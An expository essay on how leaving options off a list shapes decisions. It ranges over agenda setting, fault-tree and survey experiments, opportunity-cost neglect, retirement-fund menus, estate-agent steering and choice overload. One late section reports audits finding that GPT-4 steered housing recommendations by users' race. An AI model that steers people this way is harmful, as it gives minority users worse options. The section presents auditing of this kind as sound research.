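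Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the idea in a 1962 article, *Two Faces of Power*. They were responding to political scientists such as Robert Dahl, who had studied power in New Haven by looking at who got their way when the city made decisions. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up for decision, which they later called nondecision-making. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision-Making* describes it as suppressing challenges to the status quo and keeping new issues off the agenda. For example, a town council might never vote on rent control because the chair won't schedule it, or because tenants expect to lose and don't ask for a vote.

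The standard objection is that nobody can observe a non-decision. A vote leaves a record of who proposed what and who won, but a council leaves many questions undecided every year, mostly because nobody cares about them. A researcher who treats each missing issue as evidence of hidden power can never be proved wrong. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) adds that the concept confuses covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community does things. In the rent-control example, the chair's refusal is covert control, while the tenants' silence may not be any one person's doing.

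The objection can be partly answered, because people who suppress a challenge can leave evidence, such as a rejected petition or a motion missing from the minutes. Researchers can also compare similar places. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which a single company dominated, waited until 1962. The comparison makes it hard to argue that Gary's residents had no reason to care, although the cities differed in other ways, including their party politics.

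Neither method works well when nobody has thought of the missing proposal, or when people have quietly agreed not to make it. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues set aside the possibility that people discourage others from submitting projects. They note that this can be benign, as when environmental activists agree among themselves which projects to put forward. But the ballots would look the same if people had been threatened into not submitting a project.

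### The flying club

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe how they shaped the agenda when their large flying club voted on which aircraft to have in its fleet. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine designed an agenda to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

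The agenda influenced the decision through how it grouped and ordered the options, as well as which ones it included. Members could not vote on several hundred fleets one by one, so someone had to sort the fleets into groups and decide which question came first. The clinic committee shows how much this can matter. If the chair asks members to choose between A and B and then puts the winner against C, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. If the chair first asks whether they want C or one of the other two, Ruth and Sam vote for the pair that contains their favourite. That eliminates C, and A then beats B. Both agendas included all three sites, but the first vote on the second agenda had the same effect as leaving C out.

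The club might have chosen the same fleet under another agenda, so one meeting is weak evidence. Plott and Levine then tested agendas in laboratory experiments. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", and said nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

Voters who think ahead can resist the chair's choice of voting order. When the chair puts A against B first, Ruth can foresee that A would then lose to C, her last choice. If she votes for B instead, B wins that vote and then beats C. But a chair who wants C and expects voters to think ahead can put B against C first, then put the winner against A.

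*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) notes that earlier theory had found that strategic voting considerably reduces an agenda setter's power. That theory covered only one type of agenda, and many agendas in Congress are of other types. When the analysis includes every type that common parliamentary practice allows, the setter has more influence than the earlier theory found, even if everyone votes strategically.

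## Whether people notice missing options

People can often protect themselves against an omission if they think of the missing option. Since the 1970s, psychologists and survey researchers have studied how often people do think of missing options, mostly by giving similar groups different lists and comparing their answers.

### Causes missing from a diagram

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment about cars that won't start. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show the ways a system can fail. Theirs had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), with specific causes under each, and a seventh for "all other problems".

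Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the design in *Facts vs. Fears*. One group of 93 college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. For each branch on their diagram, including "all other problems", they estimated how many of every 100 starting failures it caused. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

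Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 percent of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 percent to "other" problems. If the students whose tree lacked those three branches had allowed for them, they would have put 46.8 percent under "other". They put 14 percent there and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent.

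The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, shows how much of the missing branches' share people moved to "other".

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the gap | Share moved to "other" |
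|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as lay people. The last column shows a larger difference, since with the same branches missing the mechanics moved about two and a half times as large a share to "other" as the students did. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so chance could account for much of that difference. The mechanics still put less than half of what they should have under "other".

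The researchers got the same result in a second study. They also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought cars were less likely to fail to start. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo reported the same error among managers.

These experiments compared people's estimates with those of other people who saw every branch, not with how often cars really break down. Naming a cause may lead people to exaggerate it. If so, the full tree produced estimates that were too high for the named branches and too low for "other". The experiments show that the list changed people's estimates a great deal, but not which list led to more accurate estimates.

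The items missing from the fault trees were also causes rather than actions, and nobody in the experiments chose anything. The students had to write a number beside "all other problems", which at least made them consider that something might be missing, and the adviser's client gets no such prompt. On the other hand, the students lost nothing by guessing badly, while the client has $50,000 at stake and a week to think. The fault trees are good evidence that people underestimate what a list leaves out, but they apply to choices between actions only by analogy.

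### Why "other" gets too little

Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is availability, the tendency to judge something as more likely when examples come to mind easily. A driver who reads "ignition system" may think of faulty spark plugs, whereas "all other problems" brings nothing particular to mind.

Another explanation is that it can be unclear where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a bad cable between the battery and the starter might count it as a battery problem if the tree has no starting branch. Some of the extra weight on the battery would then come from how people classified causes and would not be a mistake.

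According to the credibility explanation, people assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, so anything left out must be minor. The adviser's client may have reasoned this way about her mortgage.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of (availability) and how they sorted causes into categories (ambiguity). They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity the tree's designers cannot remove adds to the error. Credibility explained none of the error, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree would contain.

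If this result carries over to menus, telling people that a list is incomplete will not help much. An adviser who says "there are other things you could do with the cash" corrects the client's false belief that the list is complete, but she may still not think of paying down her mortgage. The students in the first experiment had a similar warning and largely failed to act on it. The result may not carry over fully, though, because a client who pays a professional has more reason to trust the list than a student has to trust a diagram.

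Trying to think of missing options can make a list seem more complete. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a paper from 2000, compared people who came up with a few reasons for a failure with people who came up with more. Those who produced more reasons gave "all other problems" a smaller share. They had found the task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other reasons remained. In further experiments, ease of recall influenced people who knew relatively little about the subject, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. A client who tries to list eight other uses for her money and gets stuck after three might likewise decide that her adviser's list was nearly complete.

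### Answers missing from a questionnaire

Survey questions are somewhat closer to menus, because people pick an answer from a list and the answers are often things they want. In an experiment published in 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some answered in their own words, while others chose from a card with five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours with lots of free time, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

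*Wiki surveys*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that nearly 60 percent of the answers people gave in their own words were not among the five listed on the card. The textbook adds that closed questions came to dominate surveys because they are easier to use, not because anyone had shown that they measure opinion better. Researchers could therefore leave answers out for convenience, without wanting to influence anyone.

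The card may have misrepresented fewer than 60 percent of the people who used it. Someone who answers "friendly colleagues" to the open question may have said the first thing that came to mind, and might rank job security higher after seeing it on a card. In a passage that Rosenfeld Media quotes, Schuman and Presser say that their results do not strongly support the superiority of open questions, but that eliminating them from surveys altogether "would be a serious mistake".

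One remedy is to let people give an answer that isn't listed. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this in 1987 by asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. When people answered in their own words, only about 2 percent named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Other respondents heard a deliberately poor list of just those four problems and were explicitly invited to name a different one, but 60 percent chose from the list.

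Although the interviewer invited respondents to name any other problem, most still chose one from the list. An "other" option lets people add something but doesn't remind them what they might add. Some respondents may also have taken the list as a guide to the kind of answer the interviewer wanted. Someone who writes "or suggest your own" at the bottom of a list can therefore truthfully say that the chooser was free to pick anything, even though the listed options keep most of their advantage.

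Schuman and Scott chose their four problems because people rarely mention them, so their experiment shows the effect an extreme list can have. Pew Research Center's *Pew Question And Survey Design Article 1* (2025) reports a test of a more ordinary list, from a poll about the issues that mattered in the 2008 presidential election. When interviewers read out five issues, 58 percent of respondents chose the economy and 8 percent gave an answer outside the list. When respondents had to name an issue without a list, 35 percent named the economy and 43 percent gave an answer outside those five.

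If the two groups were otherwise alike, the list reduced outside answers by about four-fifths. Some of the people affected may not have abandoned a firm opinion, since a voter who would have said "petrol prices" may think "the economy" covers it. But the list in this test included the most popular answer and allowed others, so even a reasonable list with room for additions can hide much of what people would otherwise have said. Some newer surveys, called wiki surveys, try to avoid this by showing respondents' suggestions to later respondents.

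### Other uses for the same money

Every purchase also means giving up other uses for the money, which a seller has little reason to mention. The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best alternative a person gives up. For the adviser's client, it was the interest she could have saved on her mortgage.

Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) describe in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* how one of them spent nearly an hour in a shop trying to choose between a $1,000 Pioneer stereo and a $700 Sony. The salesman asked whether he would rather have the Pioneer, or the Sony and $300 worth of CDs. He took the Sony to the till at once. He already knew that the Sony would save him $300, but he hadn't thought about what the $300 could buy.

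The researchers then tested whether other people make the same mistake. They asked 150 students to imagine they could buy a DVD they had long wanted for $14.99. Half saw the alternative described as "not buy", and half as keeping the $14.99 "for other purchases". The two descriptions mean the same thing, but the second cut the share who said they would buy the DVD from 75 to 55 percent.

In a similar experiment with real money, researchers paid 88 students $10 each and had them choose between a $10 travel mug and a ceramic one for $3.99. Pointing out that the cheaper mug left $6.01 to spend on something else raised the share who chose it from 40 to 60 percent, although with so few students the result was only just statistically significant.

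Thinking harder about the choice didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, 235 students chose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 one. Adding "leaving you $300 in cash" to the description of the cheaper stereo raised its share from 66 to 87 percent among students who simply chose, and from 70 to 86 percent among students who first had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo. Only 13 percent of the students who wrote lists without seeing that phrase mentioned anything else they could buy, compared with 30 percent of those who saw it.

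In a follow-up study, people who saw the reminder did not rate frugality as more important or expect to feel guiltier about the expensive option, which suggests that its effect did not come only from making people feel they should be careful with money. Drawing attention to the price gap, by describing the more expensive stereo as one for which buyers would "spend $300 more," had no detectable effect. Students who had listed things they would like to buy for about $20, in what looked like an unrelated study, were more likely than the others to choose the cheaper of two phones (47 percent against 30 percent).

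A later meta-analysis, which combined the results of 39 experiments from 12 articles, with 14,005 observations in all, found a much smaller effect. The average was 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. This is equivalent to the reminder multiplying the odds of choosing the option it favoured by 1.48. If 75 percent of people would buy the DVD without a reminder, an average effect would reduce that to about 67 percent, not to 55.

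The experiments by Frederick and colleagues found unusually large effects. Without them, the average effect fell to 0.16 standard deviations, which would leave about 69 percent of people buying the DVD. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, and the full set showed signs that some disappointing results had gone unpublished, though those signs were not statistically significant without the experiments by Frederick and colleagues. Almost all the choices were hypothetical. The evidence supports a real effect, but one less than half as large as the DVD experiment suggested.

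### From a vague reminder to a missing option

The figure of 0.22 measures the effect of reminding people that they can keep their money for other things, without naming them. This is different from adding an option. A reminder can't change the choice of someone who had already thought of other uses for the money, or of someone who still can't think of a good one.

A reminder's effect also depends on what it brings to mind. Frederick and colleagues found that mentioning the $300 saving was much less effective when they suggested spending it on a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. For the shopper who wanted CDs, naming them was enough to decide the choice. Telling the adviser's client "You could keep the $50,000 for something else" would probably do little, but telling her "you have a mortgage at 7 percent" could completely change her decision. The average effect of vague reminders may therefore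 be much smaller than the effect of naming a good missing option.

An experiment by Paolo Legrenzi, Vittorio Girotto and Philip Johnson-Laird, published in 1993, comes closer to the client's situation. As Frederick and colleagues describe it, participants considered an opportunity, such as seeing a film in a foreign city, and could ask questions before deciding whether to take it. They asked almost entirely about the film and hardly at all about other things to do there, such as visiting a museum or going to a sports event.

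The participants rarely asked open questions that could have helped the client, even though the researchers had invited questions. That gives some support to Tristan Harris's claim that people seldom ask what is not on a menu. But people might ask more when deciding about their savings than about an imaginary evening out.

Consumer researchers study a related failure called *omission neglect*, in which people give too little weight to missing information. For example, a shopper may judge a camera by the features in an advertisement without considering that the ad never mentions battery life. The overly trusting receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure experiments made much the same mistake. Noticing a missing *option* is harder, because a description of one camera doesn't show which other cameras, or other uses for the money, the shopper should have considered.

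### How large the effect is, and who is least affected

People overlook most of what a list leaves out, but this changes fewer decisions than one might expect. In the fault-tree experiments, both students and mechanics failed to allow for more than half of what was missing. In the purchase experiments, an average reminder would change the decisions of roughly 8 to 10 buyers in 100. These results are compatible because an overlooked option affects a decision only if the chooser would have preferred it to everything on the list, and most are not that good.

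The damage in a particular case therefore depends mainly on how good the missing option is. An experimenter who cuts branches from a diagram has no stake in which ones people would have found most important, but an adviser who earns a commission may have a reason to leave out the option the client would have chosen. These averages could thus be too low for clients of paid advisers, whose choices researchers have studied in the field.

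Knowledge of the subject gives some protection. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more made more accurate estimates, but even they did not fully allow for the missing causes. The mechanics showed the same pattern. However, such knowledge helps only if it covers what is missing, and an adviser who knows every fund on the market may still forget about mortgages.

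A habit of thinking about alternatives may also help. Frederick and colleagues gave 300 people the choice of stereos, along with a questionnaire about how easy or painful they found it to spend money. Among "spendthrifts", the reminder raised the share who chose the cheaper stereo from 41 to 87 percent. Among "tightwads", the share rose from 65 to 80 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Without the reminder, tightwads were more likely than spendthrifts to choose the cheaper stereo, perhaps because they routinely ask themselves what else the money could buy. However, the evidence that the reminder affected the two groups differently was marginal.

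Frederick and colleagues also expected very poor people to be less affected, because someone on a tight budget can see that buying one thing means going without another. But in experiments with 2,276 people, published in 2018, Plantinga and colleagues found that poor people neglect opportunity costs too. Age may matter. In a Swedish study from 2020, Persson and Tinghög found that older people were *more* likely to spend after a reminder of what else they could do with the money. The meta-analysis found no clear difference between experiments with younger and older participants, but it compared only average ages, which could hide differences between individuals.

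## Agents and firms that choose what their clients see

In a laboratory experiment, researchers know which options are missing because they removed them. But nobody has a full list of the homes an estate agent could have mentioned or the funds a pension provider could have offered, so researchers who study real agents and firms measure omissions by comparing what a client was shown with what someone else saw, such as another client who made the same request.

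The comparison also determines what researchers can learn about an agent's motives. A client gets the same short list whether the agent left a home out because it pays a low commission, because the agent is prejudiced against the client, or because the agent guessed the client wouldn't like it.

### Fund companies and retirement menus

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account in which each employee divides their savings among a menu of funds. The employer draws up the menu with the company that runs the plan, often a fund manager with its own funds to sell. Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2016), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, studied 2,494 plans between 1998 and 2009. Over that period, the typical menu grew from about 7 options to about 18, out of more than 8,000 funds a plan could have added.

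US law requires the people who run these plans to act solely in the savers' interest. But a provider earns management fees on its own funds, and it has a particular reason to protect those that do badly, because other investors are leaving them. Customers outside retirement plans withdrew a net 3.5 percent of their money from providers' funds that ranked in the bottom tenth for performance, and added a net 22.8 percent to those in the top tenth.

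A provider may keep its own funds on a menu because they are good. To rule this out, Pool and colleagues took funds that appear on many menus and compared the menus run by a fund's own provider with those run by other companies. Suppose Company A's stock fund is on the menu of a plan that A runs and on the menu of a plan that B runs. The fund has the same managers and past returns in both places, so if companies like A keep such funds more often than companies like B do, the quality of the funds can't explain the difference.

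Each year, plans removed 25.5 percent of outside funds whose returns over the previous three years were in the bottom tenth, but only 13.7 percent of the provider's own funds in that tenth. In the top tenth, both rates were about 15 percent. The pattern was similar among funds that were on their own company's menus and other providers' menus at the same time. Performance also mattered less when plans added the provider's own funds. Plans were about nine times as likely to add an outside fund from the top tenth as one from the bottom tenth, but only three times as likely when the funds were the provider's own.

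Keeping a bad fund can indirectly leave out a better one by taking up its room in the plan. Even when a plan dropped one of the provider's funds, it added another of the provider's funds in the same year 95.7 percent of the time. When it dropped an outside company's fund, it added another from that company only 43.2 percent of the time.

Savers did not undo the favouritism, although they only had to compare the funds on the menu and move their money, not think of a missing option. They put more money into funds that had done well, but most of the money that left poor funds left because the plan changed its menu. If anything, savers reacted less to poor performance when the fund was the provider's own.

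Pool and colleagues tested whether providers kept their own poor funds because they knew the funds were about to recover. They followed US stock funds for another year. The providers' own funds that had ranked in the bottom tenth and stayed on the menu trailed by about 3.96 percent a year, or $396 on $10,000 of savings, after adjustment for risk and investment style. Equally poor outside funds that stayed on menus did better by a quarter of a percentage point a month. The results were less pronounced when the adjustment ignored investment style.

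The harm was concentrated in these poor funds. Overall, the providers' own funds performed about as well as expected for their risk and style, and they charged lower fees on average than the outside funds on the same menus. A saver who avoided every in-house fund would have missed some good, cheap ones.

These results are consistent with self-interest and are evidence against inside knowledge. They don't rule out sincere overconfidence, because a company that overrates its own managers would also keep them on after several bad years. They also don't show who made each decision. Pool and colleagues point out that an employer may let the provider favour its own funds in return for cheaper administration, in which case employees pay for their employer's saving.

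Outside pressure may have reduced the favouritism. In the mid-2000s employees sued several large employers over their plans, and in 2006 Congress passed a new pension law. Up to 2006, a plan's odds of dropping an average fund were about half as high if the fund was the provider's own. From 2007 to 2009 the odds were nearly equal for average funds, but among the worst funds they were still about half as high for the provider's own.

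### Agents who avoid homes that pay them less

A home buyer's estate agent can have a similar conflict of interest, because some listings offer the agent a higher commission than others. On a $400,000 home, the agent earns $2,000 less at a rate of 2 percent than at 2.5 percent. The buyer may never learn that a suitable home with the lower rate was for sale.

Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, examined 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes that offered buyers' agents lower commission rates were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to sell than homes that offered higher rates.

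Barwick and colleagues concluded that low-commission homes do worse because buyers' agents are reluctant to deal in them. They reached this conclusion after considering whether the owners were in less of a hurry to sell or the listing agents made less effort. The working-paper version, *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle*, adds that firms and agents with large market shares bought disproportionately few of these homes.

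This is good evidence of self-interest, because neither prejudice nor a guess about the buyer's taste would easily explain it. The commission doesn't change the house, so a buyer has no obvious reason to prefer homes with higher commissions. The evidence that agents left homes out is less direct. Barwick and colleagues inferred what agents did from sales, which would look much the same whether an agent never mentioned a low-commission home or showed it and talked it down.

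The steering also gives most sellers a reason to offer buyers' agents the usual commission rate, because an owner who offers less risks a slower sale or none. Barwick and colleagues found that commission rates were uniform, and they argue that steering helps keep them that way.

### Paired tests of housing discrimination

Researchers use a *paired test* to find out whether agents show different homes to people of different races. Two trained testers, one white and one from a minority, ask about the same advertised home. They are the same sex and similar in age, and both claim finances that clearly qualify them for the home. Each separately records every home the agent mentions or shows. The white tester's list shows which homes the agent could have offered the other tester.

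The US housing department has commissioned a national study of this kind about once a decade since the late 1970s. The fourth, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), covered more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. The table shows each minority group's shortfall compared with equally qualified white testers.

| Testers | Rental homes they heard about | Rental homes they saw | Homes for sale they heard about | Homes for sale they saw |
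|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

For Black and Asian buyers, this amounted to hearing about one fewer home for every two visits.

Two visits to the same office can differ by chance, such as when someone rented a flat in between. In about half of the in-person rental visits, one tester heard about more homes than the other, and sometimes the minority tester heard about more. Turner and colleagues therefore emphasise net differences, in which visits that favoured the minority tester offset those that favoured the white tester. They think the study probably understates discrimination, because every tester was well qualified and the tests ended before anyone applied for a lease or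 a mortgage.

In one rental test, an agent showed a white tester two apartments and two hours later told a Hispanic tester that nothing was available, which was a lie if the apartments had not been taken. Such refusals have become much rarer since 1977, when agents frequently told Black testers that advertised homes were unavailable. But the gap in the number of homes that Black and white buyers see has changed little. Buyers who are shown fewer homes cannot tell that others are shown more, so Turner and colleagues recommend that fair-housing organisations send out more testers and rely less on complaints.

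Christensen and Timmins (2022), in *Sorting or Steering*, reanalysed the tests of home sales and found no statistically significant difference in how many homes agents recommended. In a corrected version, agents recommended about 0.36 fewer homes to Black buyers, with a standard error of 0.22. This estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with both no difference and the gap of half a home per visit that Turner and colleagues reported in the housing department's study.

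### Which neighbourhoods the homes were in

An agent can also show two buyers the same number of homes but in different neighbourhoods. Turner and colleagues found that white buyers were more likely than Black or Asian buyers to see homes in whiter neighbourhoods, but the reverse also happened often. Across all the tests, the neighbourhoods that agents recommended to white buyers were on average less than 2 percentage points whiter than those they recommended to the other buyers.

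A neighbourhood's racial make-up alone doesn't show whether steering left a buyer worse off. Christensen and Timmins note that steering by race is illegal, but that some buyers may prefer to live among people of their own group and may benefit from doing so. They therefore matched the recommended homes to data on local schools, crime, pollution and poverty, and reported that agents steered minority buyers towards neighbourhoods with less economic opportunity and more crime and pollution.

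Chen, Gangji and colleagues (2024) later found mistakes in the analysis, which they described in *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*. The analysis adjusted for the city each home was in, but treated every spelling of a city's name as a separate city, and Albuquerque appeared in the records under a dozen spellings. Correcting the names reduced the number of cities from 1,757 to 1,074. Some of the comparisons also counted testers of "other" race as white. Chen and colleagues agreed that the data show substantial discrimination, but most of the effects they re-estimated were smaller.

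Christensen and Timmins (2024) accepted in *Response to “The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque”* that the city names were a problem. With both corrections, 18 percent of the disputed estimates lost statistical significance and 11 percent gained it. The finding that agents had steered minority buyers away from high-income white neighbourhoods changed the most, and Christensen and Timmins now call it "merely suggestive".

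The evidence held up better for testers who posed as mothers. After the corrections, the homes that agents recommended to Black and Hispanic mothers were in neighbourhoods where the share of single-parent households was about 3 percentage points higher than for white mothers. Both teams also found that the homes recommended to Hispanic mothers were near elementary schools with lower test scores. For Black mothers, the result on test scores depends on whether the analyst drops testers of "other" race or puts them in a separate category.

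### What a paired test reveals about motives

Paired tests are a good way to show that race made a difference. Agents treated minority testers worse when the testers' race was easier to identify from name, voice or appearance, which suggests that agents were reacting to race rather than to some accidental difference between the testers.

The tests are much weaker evidence of why agents treat Black and white buyers differently. An agent may dislike Black clients, or may fear losing white homeowners' business if Black families move in. The agent may also guess that a Black buyer would rather live near other Black families, or would struggle to get a loan. The testers' stated finances make doubts about a loan hard to defend, but some agents may still have had them. A guess about where buyers want to live could explain why two testers saw different homes, but it doesn't explain well why one saw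 fewer.

Agents' remarks don't always make their motives clear either. One agent told a white tester, "I'm not prejudiced but I wouldn't recommend living in South Albuquerque", and gave the number of Hispanic residents as the reason. The agent may have been expressing a personal dislike, or assuming that a white client would share it. The client hadn't asked the agent to act on either, and would have missed the same homes in both cases.

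### Language models that recommend neighbourhoods

People looking for a home can now ask a chatbot where to search. Researchers audit the answers much as they test estate agents, by comparing what the model recommends to users of different races. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), a study of racial steering by language models in housing search, credits the first such audit of OpenAI's GPT-4 to *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), by Liu and colleagues. They found that GPT-4 steered users by race and that its default recommendations most closely matched those it gave to white users.

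The default list provides a second comparison group, which a test of human agents usually lacks because an agent who meets a client forms some impression of their race. GPT-4 gave white users something close to the default list, but gave other users a list that departed from it when they mentioned their race. If the default had fallen midway between the lists for different groups, GPT-4 might have seemed to be tailoring its answers to everyone equally. To show that the lists for other users were worse, an audit would also need separate measures of the neighbourhoods, like the data on schools and crime that Christensen and Timmins used.

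GPT-4 earned no commission on the homes, so the self-interest that Barwick and colleagues found in estate agents is unlikely to explain its recommendations, although a company could build a chatbot that favours listings the company is paid to promote. Prejudice and guesswork are as hard to separate in a model as in people, because both would produce the same list. The model may reproduce prejudiced descriptions of neighbourhoods from its training text, or it may have learned where members of each group tend to live and treat that as a preference.

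An auditor can test the second explanation by adding a sentence to the request saying, for example, that the user cares about schools and commuting time and not about who the neighbours are. If the lists still differ by race, a guess about the user's preferences no longer explains the difference well. Human testers could use the same script, but researchers can easily repeat a request to a model thousands of times, so chance differences matter much less than they do between two visits to an office. Researchers also need to repeat the audit for each new model. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 2024 result is weak evidence about what people see today.

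Comparisons between users can also miss an omission that affects everyone. A model can respect a user's stated preference and still leave out the best home that satisfies it. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a paper on AI housing recommendations, takes its title from this distinction. Suppose a model recommends the same three streets to every user who asks for a quiet street near good schools, and never mentions a fourth that is just as good and much cheaper. A paired test would find no difference between the users, because the model left out the same street for all of them.

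## Choice overload and when it occurs

An estate agent who doesn't mention a low-commission home can't justify the omission to the buyer. Others who decide which options to present have a legitimate reason to keep the list short, because people who see too many options may choose nothing, or may choose and then feel less satisfied or more regretful. Psychologists call this *choice overload*. According to standard economic theory, it shouldn't happen, because people can ignore options they don't want, so an extra option can't leave them worse off.

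### The jam experiment

The best-known evidence for choice overload comes from a tasting table that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up in an upscale Californian supermarket and described in a 2000 paper. The table held 24 exotic jams at some times and 6 at others. Every shopper who stopped received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024), 60 percent of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one. Of those who stopped, 3 percent bought a jar after seeing 24 jams and 30 percent after seeing 6.

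Of every 100 people who walked past the large display, 60 stopped and about 2 bought jam (3 percent of 60 is 1.8). Of every 100 who walked past the small one, 40 stopped and 12 bought jam, nearly seven times as many. Comparing buyers per 100 passers-by is fairer than comparing the 3 percent and 30 percent of stoppers who bought, because the large display may have attracted people who only wanted to look. These people would have lowered the percentage of stoppers who bought, even if the larger choice discouraged nobody from buying, but they would not have lowered the number of buyers per 100 passers-by.

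The coupon covered all of the brand's jams, including any not on the table. The small display therefore reduced the number of jams shoppers saw without reducing the number they could buy.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report that people with 30 to choose from enjoyed choosing more, but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they chose 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6. When Iyengar and Lepper offered to pay participants in either money or a box of chocolates, 12 percent of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48 percent of those who had chosen from 6.

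In another of their experiments, students had to write an essay. Of those who could choose from 6 topics, 74 percent handed one in, compared with 60 percent of those who had 30. The students with 6 topics also wrote better essays.

Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2004) studied the savings decisions of about 800,000 employees whose employers offered 401(k) retirement plans. Employees were most likely to join plans with fewer than 10 funds and least likely to join those with 59. But the study did not assign employees to menus at random, so a company that offers 59 funds may differ from one that offers 5 in other ways that affect saving.

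### Attempts to repeat the results

Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket, again with 6 and 24 jams. He had 504 participants, about twice as many as the original, and found no sign of overload. Greifeneder offered people 6 or 30 exotic chocolates in a laboratory and found no difference either. A similar experiment with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the effect.

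These experiments differed from the originals in small ways. German shoppers may also differ from Californian ones, though Scheibehenne and colleagues found no difference between Germany and the United States when they ran closely matched experiments in both countries. If small changes in procedure can remove the effect, the jam experiment is a poor basis for predicting how people choose from other menus.

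If large selections put customers off, shops could sell more by stocking fewer products. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite several studies of shops that reduced their ranges. Sales sometimes rose, but in many cases they fell or stayed the same.

Extra options could plausibly do harm in three ways. As a menu grows, its best options tend to become more alike, so choosing between them is harder. The best option a person turns down is also likely to be better, so she has more to regret, and a long menu may raise her hopes of finding something perfect.

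People rarely compare every option. They may take the first one that is good enough, or quickly rule out everything that lacks a feature they want. A shopper who looks at 24 jams and skips those without strawberries may be left with a consideration set of three.

### An average close to zero

Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants in all, in a meta-analysis of 13 journal articles and 16 unpublished manuscripts. Some experiments had more than one condition, which gave 63 results. On average, the small menus had 7 options and the large ones 34.

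Each result is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and a positive figure means that people did worse with the larger menu. The average was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so menu size made practically no difference on average.

However, the results varied more than chance would easily explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a variance of 0.12 between experiments, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95 percent lie between −0.66 and 0.70, so a longer menu would do moderate harm in some settings and moderate good in others. Much of this variation came from a few extreme results. When the researchers removed the six highest and the six lowest, the average stayed near zero, and the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from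 68 to 22 percent.

Scheibehenne and colleagues also looked for conditions that would predict overload. People who had clear preferences or knew the subject well did better with more options. But it made no difference whether the choice was real or hypothetical, or whether researchers measured satisfaction or the decision to choose. The number of options on the large menu didn't help predict the result either. They could not identify any condition that was sufficient to produce overload reliably.

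Five years later, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found stronger support for choice overload in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*. They analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four moderators that each reliably affected overload. Once they took these into account, the overall effect of a larger menu was statistically significant.

### The four moderators

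*Choice set complexity* depends on how the options compare in value. A set is complex if many options are attractive and none is clearly the best, or if each has features the others lack, which makes them hard to compare. Misuraca and colleagues cite Dhar (1997), who found that adding attractive options made people less satisfied and less likely to choose anything. Adding unattractive options had the opposite effect.

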